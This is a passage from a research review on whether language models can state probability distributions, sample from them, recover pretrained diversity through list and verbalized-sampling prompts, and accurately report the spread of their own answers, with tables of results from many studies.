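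Generating values in a list improved the results of three models but worsened those of the smallest. Abaskohi and colleagues suggest that the smallest model repeats values or drifts out of range as a list gets longer. The test uses only the pooled values, so a model could pass by writing the same well-spaced list every time. The gains therefore do not show that the values in a list are random.

Abaskohi and colleagues' figures show lower scores after instruction tuning for two of three small models and about the same score for the third. The base version of Qwen3.5 2B passed 16.6% of the text and code problems, and the tuned version's results work out to 13.3%. For Llama 3.2 1B, the base version passed 11.3% and the tuned version between 3% and 7%, depending on which of the paper's results one uses. Abaskohi and colleagues nevertheless write that tuning slightly raised the scores of all three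 models, which would contradict the results of Jang and colleagues.

Models can also fail at describing a distribution. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that correctly named the type and parameters of most of the distributions in its prompts. When asked for several outcomes with a probability for each, the model gave probabilities that were typically 0.71 away from the target, no better than its draws. A small model may therefore recognize a distribution without being able to write out its probabilities.

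### When the prompt does not give the target

A model told to produce a 70/30 split has nothing to be unsure about. It can copy the two numbers or turn them into 14 As and six Bs, so success shows only that it can follow the prompt. The accurate lists are therefore not evidence that a list reveals what a model is unsure about.

The list is also a poor guide to the model's own behaviour. A reader of a perfect 70/30 list would expect GPT-4o to write B in 30% of separate calls, but it never did. Here the list matches the target because it differs from the output distribution.

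Surveys are a better test of knowledge, because the prompt does not contain the results. Researchers who simulate surveys commonly describe an invented respondent in the prompt, collect one answer, and repeat this for many respondents. Jang and colleagues did this with GPT-4o on 100 questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization. They used 100 respondents described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The pooled answers differed from Pew's results by 0.46 on average. Asking GPT-4o once for the distribution of answers in the population reduced the difference to 0.22.

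The simulated respondents' answers varied far too little. In a smaller test, Jang and colleagues asked the same simulated respondent the same question 50 times, and the answer never changed for 57% of respondent-question pairs. Descriptions of people who had actually answered each question gave a distance of 0.48, so poorly chosen respondents were not the cause. The single call did better than the simulated respondents even on the 25 questions where its own estimates were worst, at 0.34 against 0.49. Changing the option order and question wording between calls reduced the simulated respondents' error from 0.46 to 0.36 and brought the differences between Democrats and Republicans closer to the real ones.

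This is evidence that a model can state a distribution that its separate answers don't show. However, the stated distribution describes how common something is in the world. A model could be certain that 60% of Americans agree with a statement, and the 60/40 split would then describe disagreement among people rather than doubt in the model. Pew publishes its results, so some may have been in the training text. Jang and colleagues caution that the stated distribution can't be checked in advance for a population nobody has surveyed.

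Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) made a similar comparison that included lists of answers, in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. They had older models estimate how particular groups, such as Democrats or women, answered two collections of opinion surveys and a new survey about which books people would read. The models either stated the distribution or wrote a string of 30 answers, such as "ABBBAAB…". For some models, they also read the probability of each option from the logits. The table shows the average distance of the estimates from the real answers.

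| Model | Stated distribution | List of 30 | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

The token probabilities were less accurate than giving every option the same share, which would have an error of 0.363. Adjusting the temperature reduced GPT-4's error to 0.273, about the same as that of its list, but reduced Llama 3's only to 0.469.

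The lists were less accurate than the stated distributions for every model, although GPT-4o did equally well with both when the prompt contained the target. Part of the difference could be noise, since Meister and colleagues calculate that 30 random draws from the real answers would miss by 0.115. But a list doesn't have to be random, and a model that had the right shares for four options could write 30 letters that matched them to within about 0.03. The models may be less accurate when they have to estimate the shares while writing the list, without first stating them. If so, a list of answers to a question with no stated target will contain counting errors as well as errors in the model's estimate of the shares. Later work, including *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), has followed the recommendation to request probabilities.

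Stated distributions do not always do better than repeated single answers. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) scored agreement with human answers on three surveys, with 100 as a perfect match. Averaged over their five main models, stated distributions scored 80 and repeated answers 64. For a small OLMo-2 model, repeated answers did better on two of the surveys, including one on US public opinion, where they scored 72 to 65. The comparison was somewhat unfair to repeated answers because it used only five per question, at a temperature of 0.7. Five answers cannot represent a detailed distribution, even if the model samples perfectly.

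Kambhatla and colleagues then used real survey answers to train a simple regression that corrects each estimated share. This raised the averages for both methods to 85, so biased answers can still be useful if their bias is consistent. They found that between one and ten real answer distributions could be enough to correct the bias.

### Taking the randomness from outside

If a model knows a distribution but cannot draw from it, one remedy is to supply the randomness. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Flipping Against All Odds*, using coin flips coded as 1 or 0. For each of 101 probabilities from 0 to 1, they had Llama 3.1 70B produce 100 flips, each in a separate call. The average gap between the requested and observed share of 1s was 0.25 when the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, and 0.12 when it gave both probabilities. A perfect sampler would average about 0.03.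 The best wording differed among the four models tested, and longer reasoning did not reliably help.

Their remedy adapts rejection sampling, a standard statistical method. Ordinary software flips a fair coin that gives 1 or 0, and the model decides whether to accept the result. If the model rejects it, the software flips again. Let p be the target probability of a 1, and let M be the larger of 2p and 2(1 − p). The model should accept a 1 with probability 2p/M and a 0 with probability 2(1 − p)/M. For a target of 70% ones, M is 1.4, so the model should accept every one and about 43% of the zeros. Out of 200 flips, that leaves on average 100 ones and 43 zeros, or about 70% ones.

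This reduced Llama's average gap across four wordings from 0.20 to 0.06, and more than halved the error in most cases across the four models. The improvement is surprising because the model still has to make a random decision. It works because one of the two decisions is always certain, which models handle well, and the fair coin reduces the effect of errors in the other. If the model accepts 60% of the 0s instead of 43%, the share of 1s falls only from 70% to 62.5%.

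Xiao and colleagues attribute the improvement more to the algorithm than to the wording of the prompt. To test this, they removed the coin, always proposed a 1, and chose the target so that the correct acceptance rate equalled the probability they wanted. The average gap was 0.12, so the wording alone seems to account for more than half of the improvement. But that benefit is fragile. When they also told the model to calculate M correctly, the gap rose to 0.18 without the coin, but only to 0.07 with it.

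The method also depends on the model varying its decisions. A model that rejected every 0 would produce only 1s for the 70% target, which is the failure the method is supposed to fix.

Gu and colleagues found that leading models can also convert a random number in the prompt into a draw from a stated distribution, though they can fail when the conversion is complex. Arabi and colleagues narrow the gap by training the model. If ordinary software is available, it is simpler to have the model state the distribution once and let the software make every draw. The draws are then independent, and any remaining error comes from the stated probabilities.

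## Whether a list recovers the variety of the pretrained model

GPT-4o could describe how Americans answer survey questions better than it could reproduce their answers one at a time. This suggests that the output distribution may be distorted, and that a list or a distribution prompt may show more of what the model learned from text. Comparing lists with independent samples cannot rule this out. Zhang and colleagues make the fullest case that post-training hides the pretrained model's variety without destroying it. When they asked a model five times for a joke about cars, it told the same joke each time. With verbalized sampling, it produced five different jokes.

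### How raters could narrow a distribution

Let π₀(y | x) be the base model's probability for response y, and r(x, y) the reward that the response earns in post-training. A common training method looks for the distribution π that maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

The second term penalizes moving away from the base model, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible π has a known form:

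π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the reward reflects both how useful a response is, u(x, y), and how typical it is. Psychologists have found that people like familiar things and tend to trust text that is easy to process, so raters may prefer predictable text even when it is no more useful. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias, and they use the base model's log-probability as the measure of typicality:

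r(x, y) = u(x, y) + α log π₀(y | x)

Here α is the strength of the bias. (Their version has another term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels out.) Substituting this reward into the solution gives

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(x, y) / β)

The last factor is the same for all equally useful responses, so among them the trained distribution is the base distribution raised to the power 1 + α/β and rescaled. Suppose α is twice β, so the power is 3, and the base model gives three equally good jokes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their cubes are 0.216, 0.027 and 0.001, which rescale to about 0.885, 0.111 and 0.004. Training therefore reduces how often the third joke appears from once in 10 runs to once in 244, on average.

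For answers of a single token, this is the same as lowering the temperature to 1/3, so sampling at temperature 3 would undo it. For longer texts, temperature acts on each token separately, and *Gacha Decoding* reports that temperatures above 3 badly damage coherence even when sampling is limited to the 10 or 20 most likely tokens. A prompt that restored the variety would avoid this problem.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and found that models repeat themselves and, more strikingly, that different models give similar answers. The theory could explain this similarity. If developers pretrain on much the same text, their base models should favour similar answers, and sharpening would push all of them towards the same few. But the similarity could also come from shared post-training data, so it doesn't show that typicality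 bias is the cause.

### How strong the bias is

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, they found that the more typical response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A response one standard deviation more typical than the other had 42% to 47% higher odds of being rated more helpful.

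However, one of two equally correct responses may be more useful because it is clearer or more complete, and a base model may well give higher probability to clear writing. Some of the estimated bias could therefore be a reasonable preference for better text.

The regression used to estimate α also measures typicality as the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole response. With β = 0.1, an α of 0.57 applied to the whole response gives a power of 6.7, which would severely collapse the distribution. Applied to the average over a 100-token response, it gives a power of only 1.06, which hardly changes the distribution. The measured bias could explain collapse in one-word answers, if it is equally strong there, but it may be too weak to explain collapse in poems.

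A second test covered four other preference datasets and five base models. Raters preferred the response that was more probable under the base model 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This test did not control for correctness, and in one dataset the rater was GPT-4 rather than a person.

Collapse can also occur without typicality bias, because small differences in reward can narrow a distribution just as much. If α is 0 but raters give one joke 0.2 more reward than another, training with a β of 0.1 multiplies the first joke's odds relative to the second by e², or about 7.

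### One item, a list or a distribution

Zhang and colleagues also argue that the form of the request should matter. A collapsed model gives its most likely response to each prompt, whether the prompt asks for one joke, a list of jokes or a list with probabilities. They conclude that a request for one item returns the base model's most likely item, a request for a list returns at best a uniform distribution over the listed items, and a request for a distribution can return an approximation of the base model's whole distribution.

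The proofs rest on strong assumptions. The first is total collapse, under which the model always gives the same response to a given prompt. Zhang and colleagues call this assumption coarse but justified in practice. *Gacha Decoding* compares normal sampling with greedy decoding (temperature 0), which should produce almost the same list in every call. On chat requests, greedy decoding reduced the diversity of three open models by 37% to 57% with verbalized sampling and by 38% to 52% with plain lists. Much of the variety in pooled lists therefore comes from differences between the lists, and these differences would not exist under total collapse.

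The other assumptions concern how someone uses the output. For a plain list, the proof assumes that the items are all different and that the reader picks one at random with equal probability, so the resulting distribution must be uniform. A list that can repeat items can represent non-uniform distributions, and GPT-4o matched a 70/30 target in lists of 20. For a distribution prompt, the proof assumes that the reader picks according to the stated probabilities, then sets those probabilities equal to the base model's. This proves that a list with probabilities can express the base distribution, but the same proof would work for any other distribution, including a wrong one. Experiments are needed to test whether models actually write the base model's probabilities.

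### The US states

The most direct experiment uses the request "Name a US state". Zhang and colleagues counted how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a collection of about 900 million web documents, as a stand-in for the pretraining distribution. They asked two models to list every possible answer with its probability, and averaged the probabilities over ten runs. The KL divergence of these averages from the corpus frequencies was 0.12 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.13 for GPT-4.1.

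A plain list of all 50 states gives each an equal share and has a divergence of 0.44, so the stated probabilities contain information about which states are mentioned more. Separate runs scored 16.2 and 14.9, but those figures are a poor measure of the size of the gap because they depend heavily on how missing answers are handled. Many states never appeared in the 500 separate answers, and the divergence would be infinite without some adjustment for them.

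The meaning of the agreement with RedPajama is less clear. The corpus counts measure how often web pages mention a state, not how often text gives that state as an answer to this request. "Washington", for example, can also refer to the city or the president. A model could also produce similar numbers by estimating how populous or famous each state is, without access to its own pretraining distribution. Comparing the stated probabilities with a base model's answers to the same request would be a better test. Zhang and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept on a simple task.

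### Forty open questions

A larger experiment used 40 questions, each with at least 20 correct answers. Eight models gave 100 answers per question. For lists and verbalized sampling, they gave 20 answers per call. Here Zhang and colleagues ignored the stated probabilities and counted how often each answer appeared. The table shows the averages across models.

| Method | KL divergence from corpus | Correct answers found | Given answers that were correct |
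|---|---|---|---|
| Separate runs | 14.43 | 10% | 100% |
| Iterative prompting | 5.38 | 51% | 96% |
| List prompt | 4.27 | 64% | 96% |
| Verbalized sampling | 3.50 | 67% | 96% |
| Verbalized sampling over several turns | 3.22 | 71% | 96% |

Asking for a list raised the share of correct answers found by 54 percentage points, and asking for probabilities as well added three more. The higher coverage partly explains the lower divergence, since missing answers increase divergence. These results are good evidence that post-trained models can name far more answers than they give in separate runs, but weaker evidence that they give them in the right proportions.

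If verbalized sampling recovered lost knowledge, it might also find more correct answers to factual questions. On 300 such questions, averaged across models, at least one of five answers was correct 43.0% of the time with separate runs, 43.8% with lists and 44.8% with verbalized sampling. Results differed widely between models. Verbalized sampling raised Claude 4 Sonnet's figure from 26% to 38% but lowered Qwen3-235B's from 60% to 50%.

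### Poems, stories and donations

Zhang and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu-3 write poems at each stage of post-training, and scored diversity as 1 minus the average cosine similarity between poems. The base model scored 45.4%. When each poem came from a separate run, the score fell to 20.8% after training on example responses and to 10.8% after training on preferences. With verbalized sampling, it stayed around 30%, about two thirds of the base model's score.

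These figures support the claim that much variety survives post-training. But as with OLMo-2, most of the variety lost in separate runs (about 70%) was lost before any preference training. This counts against typicality bias as the main cause. Similar diversity scores also do not imply similar distributions, because two sets of poems can be equally varied and have nothing in common.

People noticed the difference too. For each kind of text, 30 raters compared pairs of outputs from the same method on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Jokes scored 1.83 with separate runs, 2.93 with lists and 3.01 with verbalized sampling, so the list again accounted for nearly all of the gain. The scores were 2.74, 2.76 and 3.06 for stories, and 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39 for poems, so in both cases asking for probabilities added more than the list did. The study used only ten topics and a different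 model for each kind of text, and raters agreed only moderately about poems.

In another test, models played potential donors talking with a fundraiser for a children's charity. At each turn the model wrote several possible replies, and software picked one. This moved the distribution of donations much closer to that of real participants. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions fell from 0.39 with single replies to 0.20 with the best version of verbalized sampling. But the average error in predicting each person's donation barely changed, from 0.65 to 0.63.

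The best version picked each reply with equal probability. The version that used the stated probabilities had a gap of 0.25. This comparison gives no sign that the probabilities helped, but it doesn't isolate their effect, because the two versions also differed in whether the model or the researchers set the number of replies.

### Whether the probabilities add anything

Later studies further weaken the case for stated probabilities. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, left verbalized sampling out of their main experiments because it did no better than asking for every possible answer. They score a set of answers by dividing the total quality of its distinct answers by the highest possible total. For questions with a fixed set of answers, such as the days of the week, the score is the share of the correct answers that the model found. The table gives their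 results for 50 answers per question. They tried two wordings of the list request, one in the user's message and one in the system prompt, which holds the developer's general instructions.

| Questions and model | List, user's message | With probabilities | List, system prompt | With probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers, Llama 8B | 88.6% | 89.8% | 72.0% | 79.2% |
| Fixed answers, GPT-4o | 89.8% | 84.3% | 68.1% | 68.6% |
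| Open-ended, Llama 8B | 10.0% | 9.2% | 8.9% | 9.1% |
| Open-ended, GPT-4o | 11.0% | 8.7% | 7.3% | 7.3% |

The open-ended scores are low because the highest possible total assumes 200 perfect answers, so 50 answers can reach 25% at most. Asking for probabilities helped slightly in the system prompt, the original form of verbalized sampling, and mostly hurt in the user's message. The wording of the list request mattered more than asking for probabilities. However, these tests cover only two fairly old models, and they measure how many good answers a method finds, not whether its probabilities match a base model's.

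Asking a model for a list makes its answers more varied but lowers their quality. For a model chosen at random from a pool of 18, a set of 50 answers to a real user's request included 14 distinct ones when each call asked for one answer, and 28 when each call asked for all possible answers. Average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7 out of 10, and later answers in a list were worse than earlier ones. On another set of questions, listed answers were about a third as long as answers given alone. Treating the whole list as a sample of what the model would say therefore means including shorter and worse answers than it normally gives.

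Liu and colleagues mainly wanted to find out which model to use for each question. No model in the pool gave the best lists for every question, so they trained a router, a small program that makes the choice. It scored 26.3%, compared with 23.8% for always using the best single model and 33.0% for picking the best model for every question.

For each question, the researchers took the model that scored best when asked for one answer at a time and measured its score on lists. These scores averaged 20.4%, compared with 18.1% for a model chosen at random and 33.0% for the models that were best at lists. The score mixes variety with quality, but the result suggests that a model's variety in lists is a poor guide to its variety in separate runs.

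*Gacha Decoding* compares the methods on newer models, with up to 512 responses per request. Its diversity score can be read as the effective number of different responses, counting only those whose quality is at least 95% of the average for separate runs. These are the results for 256 responses from Claude Opus 4.8.

| Method | Chat | Images | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate runs | 1.8 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
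| List prompt | 7.9 | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| Verbalized sampling | 4.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| Gacha decoding | 13.1 | 10.0 | 11.8 |

For Opus 4.8 and the three other models in the main comparison, plain lists beat verbalized sampling on chat and images but not on stories. The researchers credit the strong results of plain lists to careful tuning of list length. They tried lengths from 8 to 256 and chose 8 for stories and 32 for chat and images, since a model can't keep track of many long stories at once. Even with 8 stories per list, only 19% of Opus 4.8's listed stories passed the quality test, compared with 47% for verbalized sampling. The prompts may explain part of that difference, because only the verbalized sampling prompt set a target length of about 400 words.

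Gacha decoding uses lists differently. The model first decides which choices will shape its response, such as a story's setting and narrator. It then lists options for one choice at a time, ordinary software picks an option at random from each list, and the model writes a response that fits all the picks. When the model picked from its own lists instead, it favoured options near the middle, and diversity on chat requests fell by half.

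Gacha decoding produced more variety than any other method. Asked for a horror story set in a Singapore apartment, Claude wrote several in the second person with Gacha decoding, but none in 256 separate runs. The chance of a second-person story in a separate run is therefore probably less than about 1.2%. Gacha decoding raised that chance by giving every listed option the same probability, however unlikely the model was to choose it. Because the method with the most variety isn't designed to reproduce a distribution that the model learned, there is reason not to treat variety as evidence that a list recovers the variety of the pretrained model.

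### Faithful to which model?

Suppose verbalized sampling worked perfectly and reported the base model's probabilities for the three jokes, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The deployed model's own probabilities are 0.885, 0.111 and 0.004, so the report would differ from its output distribution by a total variation distance of 0.285 and would not faithfully describe the model that people are using. No prompt can produce a report that matches both distributions, because the report's distances from them must add up to at least 0.285.

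One version of the ready-made prompt for verbalized sampling restricts the list to responses with a probability below 0.10. This is useful for finding unusual stories, and lowering the limit increases diversity further. But such a list excludes common answers by design, and its spread depends partly on the limit the user chose.

A defender of verbalized sampling could reply that few people care how often a collapsed model would repeat its most common joke, and that people who want variety want the base model's distribution anyway. That is a fair defence of the method as a source of variety, which is mainly how Zhang and colleagues present it.

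The argument for undoing the sharpening does not carry over to questions with one correct answer, because undoing it loses nothing only when the responses are equally useful. Suppose a base model asked for the capital of Australia gives Canberra 60%, Sydney 30% and Melbourne 10%, and raters reward the correct answer. The factor exp(u/β) in the derivation then raises Canberra's share, and a prompt that restored the base distribution would bring back a 40% chance of a wrong answer. The base distribution might still reflect doubt in the training text, but it would overstate how often the deployed model gets the capital wrong.

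Someone who sees only a list with probabilities can't tell which of these distributions it describes, if any. If a model's base version is public, researchers could test this by sampling answers to the same questions from the base and post-trained versions and measuring which distribution the stated probabilities are closer to. The Tulu-3 experiment used suitable models, but it compared only how varied their poems were.

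## Whether a model can report the spread of its own answers

A list of answers with probabilities might describe any of several distributions. The deployed model's is the easiest to check, since anyone can run the plain question many times and compare the results with the list. Unlike the 70/30 and survey experiments, this comparison tests a kind of self-knowledge, because the list has to match how the same model would answer in other runs. No prompt states that distribution, and the model can't observe it because each run has its own context.

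A model could report the spread of its answers accurately without examining its own workings. Suppose a model reports that it would answer Canberra in nine runs out of ten, and it does. It may have learned from text that people often confuse Canberra with Sydney, in which case another model could have made the same prediction. Privileged access is philosophers' term for knowing your own state in a way that others can't. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can feel but other people have to infer from your behaviour. The usual test for privileged access in a model is whether it predicts its own behaviour better than another model with the same information does.

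Comsa and Shanahan reported that a model could write a sentence and then correctly identify its own sampling temperature. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) compared such reports with the guesses of other models that received only the prompt and the sentence. The reports followed the style of the text, which any reader can judge, rather than the actual temperature.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found a similar problem in a test more closely related to uncertainty. Two models had to predict how strongly their own activations favoured a fact they had learned (Paris as the capital of France) or a false claim in the prompt (Rome). Simple classifiers that received only the input representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did at least as well as the models in all four comparisons. For Gemma 3 27B, one classifier was right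 57% of the time, compared with 48% for the model.

A model may report the spread of its answers accurately by drawing on general knowledge about AI models, but such a report is likely to be wrong wherever that particular model is unusual. The source of the report can therefore matter even to someone who only wants to know the spread.

### A summary that predicts further answers

Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026), in *SelfReflect*, asked 20 models to summarise in words all the answers they might give to a question and how likely each one was. Grading such a summary means comparing one text with a distribution over many texts. Their solution is that a good summary should predict the model's next answer as well as a set of sampled answers does. If A is the set of samples, S the summary and B a further answer, the ideal is

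p(B | S) = p(B | A)

If a model sometimes names Marseille as the main city of France but never names Orléans, a summary of its answers can understate the probability of Marseille by omitting it, or overstate the probability of Orléans by including it.

To measure this, Kirchhof and colleagues sample a new answer and remove one word, as in "The first Australian Prime Minister Edmund _ was elected in 1901." A second model, the judge, predicts the missing word twice, once from the summary and once from 50 sampled answers. In their example, the judge gives "Barton" 70% and "Deakin" 28% from the summary, and 78% and 18% from the samples. The score is the Wasserstein distance between the two predictions, so lower is better. If all pairs of different words count as equally far apart, this equals the total variation distance, which is about 0.10 here. They average the score over the words of 50 new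 answers per question and over 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. They also prove that, under mild conditions, a summary satisfies the equation above if it leads to the same predictions as the samples for every missing word.

The score was tested on summaries of known quality, written by another model that had access to the samples. A good summary scored better than one with altered facts in 98.8% of cases, and better than one that was accurate but left out some options or details in 93.2%. The score was less reliable about probabilities. A summary that includes them should score better than one that merely joins the options with "or". This happened in 80% of cases when the probabilities were given as percentages and in 73% when they were expressed in words.

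Human raters also compared pairs of summaries for 200 trivia questions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the score agreed with the majority of raters at 0.690, and the raters agreed with each other at 0.723.

### Summaries with and without samples

The table shows scores, multiplied by 1,000, for five of the 20 models. The baseline is the model's single most likely answer, with no mention of alternatives. The second column is the share of questions on which the model gave the same answer in every sample.

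| Model | Same answer every time | Single answer | Summary | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 10 samples | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17% | 94 | 94 | 92 | 87 | 87 |
| Ministral 8B | 25% | 107 | 106 | 105 | 101 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 50% | 91 | 94 | 96 | 85 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 94 | 98 | 104 | 89 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 100 | 113 | 120 | 97 | 96 |

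Asking for a summary instead of a single answer mostly lowered scores. Among the 16 models without built-in reasoning, 13 scored worse with a summary written after reasoning than with a single answer, while three small models scored about 2 points better. Four models trained to reason also scored worse with a summary, by 1 to 12 points. Kirchhof and colleagues write that no summary written without samples beat the single answer, which is slightly too strong given the gains in the three small models.

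Sample-and-summarise, the method that worked, draws independent samples and pastes them into a new prompt for the same model to summarise. With 20 samples, it beat the single answer for 19 of the 20 models and matched it for the smallest model. People who summarised samples from Qwen2.5 72B scored 90, while the model scored 88 on the same questions. These models can therefore describe their output distribution well when the prompt contains samples from it, but not from the question alone. The method takes moderately longer, averaging 4.5 seconds for a summary of 20 samples, compared with 2.5 seconds for a summary after reasoning.

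To see what went wrong, Kirchhof and colleagues classified the reasoned summaries and samples of Qwen2.5 72B by whether they contained one answer or several.

| | Summary gives one answer | Summary gives several |
|---|---|---|
| Samples contain one answer | 18% | 36% |
| Samples contain several | 7% | 39% |

For 36% of all questions, the summary offered alternatives that the samples did not contain. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the summaries and samples are nearly independent, but the summaries carry a little information about the samples. They offered alternatives for 67% of the questions where the samples agreed and for 85% of those where the samples differed. The model was prompted to give all the possible answers, so many of the invented alternatives may again result from following the prompt.

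A reasoned summary still included the correct answer more often than the single answer did, for 74% of questions compared with 71%. Sample-and-summarise included it for 76%.

### How far the result can be trusted

The single answer is a strong baseline because it is the best possible summary when a model gives the same answer in every run, which happened on up to 71% of questions. Among the 16 models without built-in reasoning, those with more such questions also tended to lose more by giving a reasoned summary (the correlation is about 0.73). Much of the loss therefore probably comes from adding alternatives on questions where the model's answers did not vary. That is still a failure of self-report, since an accurate report of the model's distribution would give one answer on those questions, and sample-and-summarise improved on the same baseline. Separate scores for the questions where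 the samples differed would show whether unaided summaries are any good when the answers do vary.

The score also depends on the judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, though Kirchhof and colleagues report that other judges gave similar results. A bigger concern is that the score agreed least with human raters, at only 0.33, on the comparison that matters most here, between the single answer and the reasoned summary. The raters' agreement with each other was also low, at 0.45. The small differences in the table are therefore weak evidence, but Gemma 3 27B's 20-point drop is harder to dismiss.

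The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the largest had about 100 billion parameters. Newer models might do better, and the evidence on them comes mainly from tests of whether models can predict their own behaviour.

### Predicting oneself and predicting others

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes mixed early results. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, which suggests that it used information the records did not contain. But *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the finding that models predict other models better the more similar they are. Since every model is most similar to itself, it should predict itself best even without special access. *Language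 Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) therefore compares models with nearly identical knowledge. A model's judgements about sentences, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted the other model's.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports a more positive result without fine-tuning. Averaged over four tasks, models predicted their own outputs better than other models did (p = 0.021). In one task, which comes close to reporting an output distribution, a model reasoned through an ethical dilemma ten times, which gave an average probability for each of two options. It then had to predict its reasoned choice without doing the reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were.

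This doesn't have to be self-knowledge, because asking for a prediction may just lead the model to weigh the dilemma more carefully. Naphade and colleagues' analysis of Qwen3-32B is consistent with this explanation. The prediction prompt spread the model's attention more widely over the text, which they suggest produces a broader analysis, as reasoning would. The comparison between models also doesn't include two nearly identical models.

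In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) added stricter controls. They tested 12 models, including versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on nine evaluations of behaviour. In one, a model had to predict, for each of many school and university subjects, how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user disagreed. The table shows how well different predictions correlated with a model's actual behaviour.

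| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's account of itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, with its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| The same, with the exact test questions instead | 0.24 |
| Its account of AI agents in general, with the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' accounts of themselves, with the exact test questions | 0.35 |
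| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Models made better predictions when they had more information, but not when they were asked about themselves. When a model was given the exact questions, its predictions correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with the behaviour of other models. The newest models were not detectably better than the small ones, although the margin of error does not rule out a small improvement. For harmful behaviours, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

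These results concern rates over many prompts, not the spread of answers to one prompt. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the difference matters because a single pass through the network contains information about the response to the current prompt but not about a rate across many contexts. For a one-word answer, the probabilities of all the alternatives are in the logits when the model answers, so it could in principle learn to report them. For an answer that follows a long chain of reasoning, however, no single pass computes the spread.

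### Training a model to agree with its own reports

Kirchhof and colleagues tried to teach Qwen3 8B to report the spread of its own answers, using 10,000 summaries made by sample-and-summarise. The scores improved on the training questions but not on new questions from the same dataset, so the model seems to have memorised the summaries.

A simpler report was easier to teach. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) drew ten answers to each of 5,654 questions and added a hedge to every answer, from "impossible" to "certain", according to how many of the others agreed with it. They trained the model on these hedged answers. On the faithfulness score for wording, where 0.5 means no relation, OLMo2 13B rose from 0.52 to 0.78. It also rose from 0.53 to about 0.76 on two other sets of questions, while accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6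 percentage points. The hedged answers can sound odd, as when the trained model was asked who directed "Two of Us" and answered that it was unlikely to be Bryan Elsley.

A hedge requires only one estimate, about an answer the model has already chosen, while a summary must also name the alternatives. The trained model may also have learned which kinds of questions, such as those about obscure films, produce disagreement. Eikema and colleagues did not compare its hedges with an outsider's predictions, so the improvement is evidence that its reports are useful, but not that it has privileged access to its own uncertainty.

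*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) shows how much of the signal such training can lose. Agreement among ten samples predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.999. Gemma 3 4B was trained to state a confidence based on that agreement, and its stated confidence scored 0.774. The paper counts this as recovering 77.5% of the signal, but chance is 0.5, so the share recovered above chance is closer to 55%.

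Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, argue for making agreement between a model's reports and its behaviour a general training goal. Ordinary training scores one response at a time, so it can't penalise a mismatch between responses. They propose to maximise

L(θ) + λ × E[φ(x₁, y₁, …, xₙ, yₙ)]

where L is the usual training objective for a model with parameters θ, φ scores how consistent a group of responses is, and λ sets the weight of consistency. In one example, a model states the probability that it will answer a question correctly and then answers it many times, and φ compares the stated probability with the share of correct answers. That version rewards calibration and needs an answer key. One that rewarded faithfulness would need only the model's own samples.

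Training can close the gap by changing the report to match the behaviour, as with the hedges, or by changing the behaviour to match the report. The training method of Arabi and colleagues comes close to the second. For a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, the method cut a small model's probability of writing "heads" from 68% to 4%.

In the first approach, training can change the behaviour that the model is learning to report. This happened when Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour, so the models' reports partly described how they had behaved earlier. Repeating the sampling during training could correct for this, but would take more compute.

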